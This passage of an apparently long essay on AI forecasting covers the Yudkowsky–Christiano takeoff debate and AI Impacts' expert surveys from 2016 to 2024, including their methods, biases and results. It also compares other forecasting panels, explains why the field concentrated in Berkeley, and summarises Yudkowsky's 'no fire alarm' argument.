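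Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about AlphaGo, the program with which Google DeepMind beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017. Yudkowsky saw it as a break in the trend. Christiano thought the gain amounted to a few years of progress and came from a large laboratory taking over a problem from individual programmers. He did not expect such easy gains in a field where many companies had already invested heavily. He thought the relevant historical record was how large, competitive industries improve, and that a small idea rarely has an enormous effect in them.

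Nuclear weapons fit this explanation fairly well. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 money, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before, so spending jumped along with explosive power. Christiano accepted that the same could happen in AI. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if research spending reached $1 trillion in a single year, after totaling $100 billion over all previous years.

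Bensinger doubted that people could learn much about general intelligence by counting past jumps. He imagined an alien telling someone in 1800 that new physics would one day let one bomb destroy a city. To judge whether such a bomb might also destroy the Earth, that person would need to learn about the physics, and the history of ship and building sizes would be almost no help. He thought people should likewise judge the effects of the first AI that can do science by considering what scientific reasoning makes possible, and they already know that human intelligence took over the world.

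Shah thought the count was still the right place to start. If one technology in 20 had a sudden, very large effect, someone who knows nothing else should give a new technology a 5 per cent chance of having one, and change that figure on learning more. "Entirely new physics" would be a good reason to raise it. But Shah saw no equivalent for AI, because he did not think a human brain was fundamentally different from a neural network. He suspected that this was close to the real disagreement, which more cases from the history of technology could not settle.

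The 5 per cent was only an illustration, but a commenter on MIRI's *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* challenged it, having compiled a separate list of technologies and found that big jumps were much more common. AI Impacts' figure of 32 per cent is also higher. But many of the jumps in these lists had little immediate effect on the world. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. If only jumps with a very large effect count, 5 per cent may not be far wrong.

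Christiano wanted to test the two views on the near future instead. He complained that Yudkowsky kept saying events had caught gradualists by surprise, without predicting in advance anything that a gradualist would not. They discussed a bet on Codex, OpenAI's code-writing program. Christiano expected it to start with less than $10 million in annual revenue and then roughly double that every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. His confident predictions were about what AI would do once it far exceeded human ability, so almost nothing that happened to Codex could have counted against them.

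## Surveying AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

Published predictions about AI come mostly from people with a reason to publish them. AI Impacts tried to avoid this selection bias by surveying AI researchers directly. Grace led its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

Before this survey, Müller and Bostrom at Oxford gave a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Their results depended on which groups they chose. Grace and her colleagues instead wrote to everyone who had recently published in the main AI venues, so the editors and referees of those venues determined who was surveyed.

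### Who receives the survey

For the first two rounds, AI Impacts invited authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 another team was running its own survey, so AI Impacts randomly divided the authors between the two surveys and wrote to about 4,271 of them. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to about 20,000 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed account of the 2022 and 2023 rounds, reports that authors from the old and new venues held similar opinions. The larger pool therefore doesn't explain why the forecasts changed in 2023.

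AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace published in October 2025 to answer critics of the survey's methods, describes how the project tries to get a fair sample. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts offered each participant $50 and sent many reminders. Before the survey opened, test respondents worked through the questions aloud so that the designers could hear how people understood them.

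The survey takes about 15 minutes, far too little time for one person to answer every question, so AI Impacts gives each person a random selection. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. Each person was asked about only four of them, which gave around 250 estimates per task.

AI Impacts also varies how it words its questions. Half of the respondents estimate how likely AI is to reach a milestone within fixed numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 50. The other half estimate how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Each respondent gets the same format throughout.

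### Turning three answers into a curve

Either format gives three points for each person, each consisting of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to them, a curve that starts at zero today and rises towards certainty. Two numbers control the curve, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches over time. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i's curve gives to a milestone within t years, the combined forecast of n people is

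F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + ... + Fₙ(t)] / n.

Most headlines give the year in which the averaged probability, F(t), reaches 50 per cent, which isn't the typical respondent's own 50 per cent year. Suppose three researchers give AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 5, 25 and 60 years respectively, and a 90, 40 and 20 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. Their average for 20 years is 50 per cent, so the combined date is 20 years away, although the middle researcher would say 25.

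The wording of the question has a much larger effect. In 2023, people who were given probabilities and asked for years expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 17 years, while people who were given years and asked for probabilities expected it within 34. AI Impacts found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022. In an earlier preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote that they did not know which format was more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. The combined answer was 24 years, but a different weighting could have moved it by several years.

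Comparisons between rounds are safer because every round mixes the two formats. Even the 34-year answer in 2023 was shorter than the combined 37-year answer in 2022, so researchers really had moved their forecasts earlier.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting two points on the probability curve instead of a single middle year. It treats the automation of tasks and of occupations together, and suggests saying that experts give a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and 80 per cent by 2103. The better-known summary of the 2023 survey is a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2047. The two summaries give very different impressions of how soon researchers expect AI to outperform people.

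In December 2024 AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 data and its code, which lets outsiders try other ways of combining the answers. Small errors in the code seem to matter little. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, and later changes to the code and data cleaning moved it only to 2060.

### Results of the four rounds

AI Impacts collected the 2024 answers that December but did not publish them until September 2026. The table's figures for that round come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, gives the same median for the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power.

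| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labor | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT was released between them. AI had advanced considerably from 2016 to 2022, yet the forecast date moved by only one year. Researchers may have reacted more to ChatGPT than to years of steady progress, in which case their forecasts will probably jump again after the next surprise.

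The last column combines answers to different questions. In 2016 AI Impacts asked only about "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as an example. From 2022 it also asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the table's later figures are for that question. In 2023 it used three versions of the question. One covered only the next hundred years, and another covered only the failure to control AI. The version about control had a median of 10 per cent, and the other two had medians of 5 per cent.

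The median doubled in 2024, but this exaggerates how much opinion changed, since the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median from 5 to 10. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance, depending on the wording. In 2024, 51 per cent did so across the three versions, just enough to put the median at 10.

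In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought that good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Respondents also disagreed about how to address the risks. Asked in the 2024 survey which speed of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. They agreed more about safety research, with 72 per cent wanting more of it.

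Researchers also disagree about dates more than they realise. In 2023 their forecasts for HLMI varied widely, and those whose first degree was from Asia expected it 11 years sooner than the rest. But when AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, only 10 per cent said "a lot".

The survey also covers MIRI's old question of how fast AI will improve after it reaches the human level. The median respondent in 2023 gave about an even chance that one argument for rapid progress was broadly correct, namely that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. But the median chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession was 10 per cent within two years of HLMI and 60 per cent within thirty. Müller and Bostrom's experts had similarly expected superintelligence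 less than 30 years after human-level machines. The typical researcher thus takes Yudkowsky's argument seriously but expects a much slower takeoff than he did.

Another question may help explain this. Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 how much slower AI would have progressed over the previous decade with only half as much of each input. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the price of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that less work by researchers or less progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. If that is right, adding many artificial researchers without extra computers would speed up progress less than Yudkowsky supposed. But many respondents answered exactly 0 or 100 per cent, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

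### Two similar questions, 56 years apart

Machines reach high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) when they can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They reach full automation of labor when people could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Under both definitions, respondents should ignore whether anyone would use the machines and leave out tasks where being human is essential, such as sitting on a jury.

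In every round of the survey, the forecast date for full automation was later than the date for HLMI, by 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Full automation should come no later than HLMI, because an occupation consists of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether researchers really expect people to have AI that does everything better and then sit on it for generations, even while AI does AI research better and more cheaply than humans. He suspected that respondents were choosing not to think very hard and were assuming that life would continue as normal.

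AI Impacts doesn't know what causes the gap, but Grace and colleagues suggest several possibilities in the preprint. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so a researcher who fears a war or a ban on AI could give a later date for full automation without being inconsistent. The automation question also follows questions about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and a request to name a job that will be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about specific jobs may find full automation harder to imagine than people who have only read the words "every task".

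Respondents may also picture physical work when asked about occupations and computer work when asked about tasks, but their own examples only partly support this. When they named a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was their own field, computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Manual trades were not in the top five. The expectation that computing jobs will last longest already looks doubtful now that AI writes most of the new code at Anthropic.

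The gap in years also makes the difference in opinion look larger than it is. In the 2023 survey, the dates for a 10 per cent chance were only ten years apart, 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation. The average of many people's probability curves rises slowly in later years because some people put the event centuries away. If the chance of full automation were 35 per cent in the year that HLMI reached 50 per cent, and then rose by 0.2 percentage points a year, it would take another 75 years to reach 50 per cent.

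Another calculation gives some support to the earlier dates. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their area of AI had covered since they joined it. At that rate, the median area had 19 years to go in 2023, close to the 24 years forecast for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. But HLMI requires human-level performance in every area, and half of the areas would take longer than the median.

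Anyone planning around the 2024 survey therefore has to choose between a wait of 18 years and one of 74. The two answers should at least appear together, because giving only the HLMI date makes researchers sound much surer than they are that AI is close.

### The people who did not answer

In 2024 AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't, and people worried about AI may have been keener to take part.

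One critic in the online discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, AI Impacts' illustrated summary of the 2023 results, thought that a response rate of 15 per cent left too much room for bias. The critic calculated that AI Impacts had paid respondents about $138,000, and proposed inviting a random 4,000 people and offering each perhaps $100. That would cost less only if fewer than 1,380 people, or about 35 per cent, replied. Even at the same cost it might be a better survey, since 1,380 replies from 4,000 people would leave a much smaller share of views unknown than 2,778 from 20,000. Christiano asked the critic how large the bias was likely to be.

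In the 2024 results, about ten of every 100 people invited had replied, and about five of those ten gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or something similar. If only 25 of the 100 held that view, five of those 25 replied, compared with five of the other 75. Worried researchers would then have been about three times as likely to reply as everyone else.

AI Impacts found no group whose response rate differed that much from the average. In 2023 women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as the average person invited, and they generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They made up only about a tenth of the people invited, so their lower response rate can't have changed the results much. People who had studied in Asia were 84 per cent as likely to take part, and they expected HLMI sooner and gave a higher chance of disaster. Correcting for this would make the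 results more alarming. These checks compare people by sex and where they studied, so they can't show directly whether opinion about AI affected who replied.

AI Impacts also compares its response rate with those of other surveys. Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26 per cent, but suggested that a survey with more than 20,000 invitations should expect around 10 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers, with a response rate of 4 per cent. These comparisons show that ESPAI's response rate is no worse than those of similar surveys, but a sample can still be biased when the response rate is typical.

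AI Impacts probably also invited too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which have published less and less at the six venues it used to choose invitees. These researchers have seen unreleased systems and may expect faster progress than academics do. They also have a financial interest in their employers' success, and nobody knows how much this affects their predictions.

According to SMARTmania, the non-profit Palisade Research interviewed twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at two of these companies, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. Palisade found its subjects through personal contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented, so the interviews do not replace a representative survey.

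### Does the survey exaggerate the danger?

Each respondent was randomly assigned only one of the three versions of the extinction questions, so each version received far fewer answers than there were respondents. Some critics took this to mean that most respondents had skipped the questions. AI Impacts reports that at least 95 per cent of respondents in 2023 answered a version of each kind of extinction question. About 95 per cent of those who answered anything reached the final page.

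It is harder to rule out that people interested in AI risk were more likely to start the survey. Grace agrees that they probably were, and says several people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. But only about 10 per cent of respondents called the social effects of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest. More importantly, people who had thought about the subject only a little or very little gave the same median chance of disaster, 5 per cent, as the whole sample in 2023, so enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce that median.

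*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of the audience at a Harvard University event, who did choose to take part because of the subject. The poll adapted a question from the 2023 survey. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among the researchers. The poll took place more than two years later and changed the wording a little, but such a large difference suggests that ESPAI's respondents were not simply people already drawn to the subject of AI risk.

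The survey figures may mean less than they appear to, because people who aren't used to very small probabilities may write 5 per cent when they mean "unlikely". Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that one group gave chances of extinction almost a million times lower after seeing examples such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning and being told to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would more naturally write 0 or 1 than 5. She also points out that nobody seems to have repeated the result, and that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of the others. These are good reasons to think that respondents meant more than one in a million, but they don't show that a researcher who writes 5 per cent can distinguish it from 2 or 10 per cent.

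AI Impacts admits that the question's wording is a problem, because "severe disempowerment" could include a world in which people live comfortably but machines make every important decision. Grace accepts that respondents may assign only a small part of the total probability to literal extinction, since some of them wrote about other dangers in their comments. A headline that AI researchers see a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is therefore wrong, even though the question contains the words "human extinction".

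In 2024, 83 per cent of the researchers surveyed thought that AI's help in spreading false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent said the same about a powerful AI with badly set goals. When O'Donovan and colleagues let people name their main concern in their own words, 3 per cent named a threat to humanity's existence, according to Portfolio. Someone can, without contradiction, give disaster a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about deepfakes, which already exist.

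### The sponsor's stake

MIRI employs AI Impacts' staff and uses the survey's results publicly. Open Philanthropy paid for much of the survey and also funds work on AI risk. Both would find a reassuring result inconvenient. Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on that and then bias the questions.

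Grace's reply addresses deliberate distortion better than the more ordinary kind, in which people who share a concern write questions about it and notice the answers that support it. The surveys' procedure is better evidence about that kind of bias than anyone's motives are. AI Impacts has kept nearly the same questions since 2016, so nobody could adjust them later to get a desired trend. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of the names and logos of MIRI, AI Impacts, FHI and Oxford, and the logos made no clear difference to the response rate, though she says this was not a careful experiment. The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys have also passed peer review.

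The presentation calls for more caution. AI Impacts titled the 2024 results *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". It could instead have highlighted that researchers put full automation of labor in 2098, or that as many wanted faster progress as slower. On the same page, AI Impacts calls the 2024 survey the largest of its time, although it lists 2,778 respondents for the previous year. That is probably a careless mistake, but it makes the new survey sound more authoritative than it is.

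### Three milestones

HLMI may be decades away, but some of the forecasts about individual tasks can already be checked. AI Impacts counts a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to try.

In 2023, researchers gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could download a language model and fine-tune it (train it further for a particular use) without help. AI could probably do this by 2026, since the models in METR's test made small contributions to a harder training job.

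The Putnam competition is a difficult mathematics examination for North American undergraduates. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to match its best entrants in about 2050, and by 2023 they expected this within ten years. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 examination, where the best human score was 90. The score was self-reported and the problems were already public, but even a much lower score would have beaten the students about 25 years earlier than researchers forecast in 2016.

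Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop employee by about 2022, but those surveyed in 2023 still thought this was some years away.

These cases suggest that researchers have been too pessimistic about reasoning and too optimistic about robots, but three tasks out of 39 are too few to establish this. A task becoming feasible before or after its 50 per cent date doesn't by itself refute the forecast, because if researchers judge probabilities well, about half of all tasks should become feasible before that date. A proper test would therefore need an agreed verdict on every task.

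In 2023 researchers expected AI to need 17 years before it could install the wiring in a new house, and 19 before it could research and write a high-quality machine learning paper. If they have made the same mistake again, AI will write the paper before it can wire the house. An intelligence explosion requires AI that can do AI research, so a mistake about when AI could write such a paper would matter much more than one about when it could do electrical work.

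Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, researchers in the newer surveys gave later dates for 15 and earlier dates for three, even though they expected HLMI sooner than before. The task dates moved later partly because any task that researchers had expected in 2022, but that nobody had achieved by then, had to get a later date.

### Other panels and other definitions

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better forecasts. The Institute surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists, including staff of the leading AI companies, whom ESPAI largely misses. It also surveys superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions on other subjects, and members of the public.

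Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit a forecast and update it at any time. Its forecasters are self-selected, as were the people who published predictions, but the site scores them on questions that have been settled.

| Forecast | What AI has to do | Middle date |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| ESPAI, December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2098 |
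| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | Beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass the tests for a "general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass the tests for "weakly general AI" | August 2028 |

The Metaculus dates are much earlier partly because its questions require much less. A "general AI system" has to pass for human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to identify the machine, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and do well on sets of exam and programming questions. "Weakly general AI" has to pass only a few easier tests, one of which is playing an old video game. A system could pass all of these tests and still be unable to run a business or a laboratory, so the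 2032 date is compatible with a much later date for HLMI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI is harder to compare with HLMI. It leaves out mainly physical jobs, which makes it easier to satisfy, but it requires AI to beat a very good professional and not just an ordinary worker. The experts' median date of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. In the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert put the chance of that at 80 per cent. Together, these answers imply a roughly 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so the experts' unconditional median date would be later than 2050.

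The Institute's experts were thus more cautious than ESPAI's respondents were about HLMI, even though they answered more than a year later, after a good deal of further progress. The type of expert may explain part of the difference, since economists often expect new technology to spread slowly. But the choice of question may well matter more, since ESPAI's date for full automation is almost fifty years later than the Institute's, and those two definitions differ mainly in whether they include physical work.

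The Institute's survey has an advantage over ESPAI because it also asks about measurements that will be available soon. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with 80 per cent success, measured by how long a skilled person would take. When the Institute's survey began in April 2026, the record was an hour and a half. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. The groups differed much more on eight-hour tasks, which superforecasters expected AI to manage in 2028, experts in 2030 and the public in 2037.

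## Why forecasting stayed in and around Berkeley

MIRI, AI Impacts and METR all work mainly in Berkeley, and Daniel Kokotajlo started another forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, there in late 2024. But researchers in Oxford did much of the early work, and Epoch AI, one of the largest forecasting organisations to appear since, has no central office.

### Who worked where

METR began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and counts 2023 as its first full year. It wants its staff in Berkeley. METR's *Technical Recruiter*, a 2024 job advertisement, required at least one to three days a week in the office there. By June 2026, according to METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, its technical staff came in three to five days a week. METR mostly measures what current systems can do, but with a forecaster's purpose, which was to give early warning before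 AI agents "might dramatically improve themselves", the process Yudkowsky tried to model in 2013.

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years. According to the project, its original name was Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc. It started in Berkeley, but not all of its staff have to live there. Brendan Halstead, a lead author of its forecasting model, was still finishing a degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2026. Open Philanthropy, which employed Muehlhauser and Cotra when they wrote their reports on AI timelines, had its head office across the bay in San Francisco.

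Epoch AI started in April 2022 with seven founders. Within about a year it had 13 people, equivalent to nine full-time staff, according to its *2022 impact report*. In June 2026 Epoch AI called itself "fully remote" and was hiring in time zones from California to central Europe. But it has some presence near Berkeley, since in September 2026 the job site Built In Calgary listed an Epoch job that involved working with colleagues in person in the San Francisco Bay Area.

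| Organisation | Active | Where people worked | Link with MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | 2005 to 2024 | Oxford | Joint papers and advice |
| AI Impacts | Since 2014 | Mainly Berkeley | MIRI sponsored it |
| Epoch AI | Since 2022 | Remote | A shared funder |
| METR | Since 2022 | Berkeley | Grew out of Christiano's ARC |
| AI Futures Project | Since 2024 | Started in Berkeley | One of its research leads came from MIRI |

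The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus collect forecasts online from people in many places, so the address of their offices matters little.

Forecasting stayed in Berkeley after 2013, but it also continued in Oxford for years and spread much more widely from 2022. The concentration in Berkeley looks greater than it is to anyone who starts with MIRI and follows its former staff and its funders, because they lead mostly to organisations there. The university economists who wrote about automation and growth in 2017, for example, belonged to none of these organisations.

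### Plans, money and a legal home

Anyone planning AI safety work needs views on timelines and takeoff, whatever city they work in. FHI (2017) listed AI strategy among its four research areas, along with "macrostrategy", the study of what matters most for humanity's long-term future. When Epoch announced its launch, it said it would support AI strategy by improving forecasts. The need to plan explains why people kept forecasting after MIRI turned to mathematics, but not why they did so in Berkeley.

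The amount of forecasting depended heavily on funders who wanted it. Open Philanthropy initially gave Epoch $1.96 million. Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists grants under the new name totalling about $34.6 million from March 2025 to October 2026. That is about 14 times the $2.4 million in known grants to AI Impacts from 2015 to 2023. Because Epoch is a remote organisation, grants of this size suggest that the funder did not insist on Berkeley.

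MIRI's own finances are also evidence that a lack of money does not fully explain why it moved away from forecasting. In 2013, when it could pay for very little research, it gave forecasting a minority of its budget. By 2017 it was much richer. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) calls that year its best to date for fundraising, thanks to Open Philanthropy and to donors who had made money from cryptocurrency. MIRI could have used the money to return to forecasting, but it expanded research that relied on programming and experiments, and looked for engineers. Its main argument in 2013 had been that too few people could do strategic research well, and more donations would not have changed that.

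MIRI's role as a legal home mattered a good deal to AI Impacts and helps to explain how it survived on small grants. MIRI even listed Grace on its team page as "Researcher, AI Impacts". This sponsorship does not explain why the other organisations chose Berkeley. A sponsor can run a payroll from anywhere, as Rethink Priorities, a research charity, did for Epoch and its remote staff. METR began inside ARC, and the AI Futures Project is itself a registered charity.

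### Colleagues and companies nearby

Personal ties explain the location better. If people kept forecasting because they knew and lived near others who did, new organisations should recruit from older ones in the same place. Three of the seven people on the AI Futures Project's team had worked for AI Impacts, MIRI or Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley. MIRI also encouraged such contacts directly when it helped set up a co-working space in 2021 or 2022 for other organisations concerned with AI risk, including Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.

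Staff lists are ambiguous evidence, however. Few people have experience forecasting AI, and a new organisation might hire the same people even if they lived on different continents. Epoch's growth shows that forecasters don't have to share an office. Living close together probably made it easier to start projects in Berkeley, but it was not necessary for the work.

Proximity to the AI companies is another possible explanation for the later years. OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, and METR sometimes tests models in collaboration with companies like these. An organisation like METR, which needs access to unreleased systems and the trust of the people who build them, has a reason to be nearby, while one like Epoch, which works mostly from published data, can be anywhere. This doesn't explain AI Impacts' location, because it started in 2014, before either company existed.

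### FHI's growth and closure

In the first years after 2013, Berkeley's forecasters had a strong partner in Oxford. Bostrom finished *Superintelligence* there, and FHI gave AI Impacts one of its first two grants. In mid-2017 FHI was still expanding and had just secured 50 per cent more office space. It also covered four subjects, including biological risk, so it could not spend all its time on AI forecasting. But there is little sign that Oxford's limits pushed forecasters to California in those years.

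The limits became serious in 2020, when, by FHI's account, the university's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. The freeze meant that FHI couldn't replace people when their contracts ended or they found better posts. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed in April 2024.

FHI's closure made Berkeley relatively more important, because it removed the main institution outside California that had shared MIRI's questions from the start, but it came too late to explain how Berkeley got its position. METR and the AI Futures Project both started after the freeze, which is consistent with Berkeley taking over work that FHI could no longer do. But Epoch started then too, and ChatGPT increased interest in AI forecasting everywhere. Work on the subject also continued in Oxford. Forethought, which published Eth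 and Davidson's study of a software intelligence explosion in 2025, works largely from there.

### Three people who moved on

Muehlhauser, one of MIRI's main forecasters, left in 2015 and joined the research staff of GiveWell, from which the funder Open Philanthropy later separated. At Open Philanthropy he continued the work he had begun at MIRI, still doubtful about how much forecasters could know, and finished his review of past AI forecasts in 2016.

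Nick Beckstead, the philosopher whose dissertation Muehlhauser had held up as a success, had taken a similar route. By October 2017 Beckstead was at Open Philanthropy, where he investigated a $3.75 million grant to MIRI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. Because the funders and researchers had known each other for years, it is hard to say whether money or personal ties kept the work going.

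Christiano moved away from forecasting as his main job. After founding AI Impacts with Grace, he worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, though he kept writing and arguing about takeoff speeds. He left OpenAI around the beginning of 2021 and started ARC, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. ARC was an alignment organisation, but its evaluations team became METR, whose measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete are now among the most widely used data in forecasting. Christiano thus turned from technical work to strategy more than once, as Muehlhauser had hoped mathematicians would, though he is unusual enough that his example is weak evidence about others.

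Kokotajlo's career is the best evidence that AI Impacts trained forecasters. By his own account on the AI Futures Project's blog, he was a doctoral student in philosophy at the University of North Carolina and left to work at AI Impacts. He then went to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, and in 2022 to OpenAI. He resigned in 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time of AGI. In 2021 he had written *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI from 2022 to 2026. The AI Futures Project says the forecast held up well, but Kokotajlo directs the project.

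His method differs from the one he would have seen at AI Impacts, which broke large questions into small ones. A scenario joins many guesses into one story. A story is easier to remember and shows how events might affect one another, but each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. The AI Futures Project also builds a quantitative model of AI progress, so it still uses the older approach.

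All three men are well known because their later work succeeded. Their careers show how one person could carry forecasting from one organisation to another, but not how many people who worked on it in Berkeley gave it up.

### Yudkowsky against waiting for a forecast

In October 2017 Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that people should not wait for agreement about timelines before they start work on AI safety. He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley reported in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

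Yudkowsky thought the students had enough evidence of a fire but were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but it works because everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm, and that until somebody built it, people would be able to dispute every sign that it was near.

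He supported this with cases in which even the inventors were surprised. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before his own pile in Chicago sustained one. The date of an invention depends on what the best-informed people know, and most experts are not among them. Experts also tend to judge a problem's difficulty by the tools they have. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years it took before one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field had once been able to do with neural networks, and the most common answer was five.

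Yudkowsky also doubted that people who put AGI far in the future based their dates on any model. At a conference where most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that it was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers, which were putting away dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them and scoring 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, a test of whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored 50 to 60 per cent on the schemas. Within months a paper reported up to 70, which made that prediction look less safe, though it had not failed.

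Yudkowsky took the gap of about 75 years between the two dates in AI Impacts' 2016 survey as further evidence that respondents were giving socially acceptable answers to a question they could not answer. One reader suspected that the order of the questions had caused the gap. This reader agreed that respondents had not thought hard, but found the result less extreme than Yudkowsky made it sound.

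Another reader compared the problem to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 rolls, even just before the 1 appears. Someone who predicts "20 more rolls" at that moment will look as wrong as Wilbur Wright, even though the estimate was sound. The comparison weakens Yudkowsky's historical cases, which he chose because the invention came soon after the prediction. He admitted that people who had said "fifty years" much earlier were sometimes right. But the comparison strengthens his practical advice, because a person who expects to wait 20 rolls should still give the next two rolls nearly a 10 per cent chance of producing a 1 (1 − 0.95²). For a danger as serious as AGI, that chance is reason enough to prepare.

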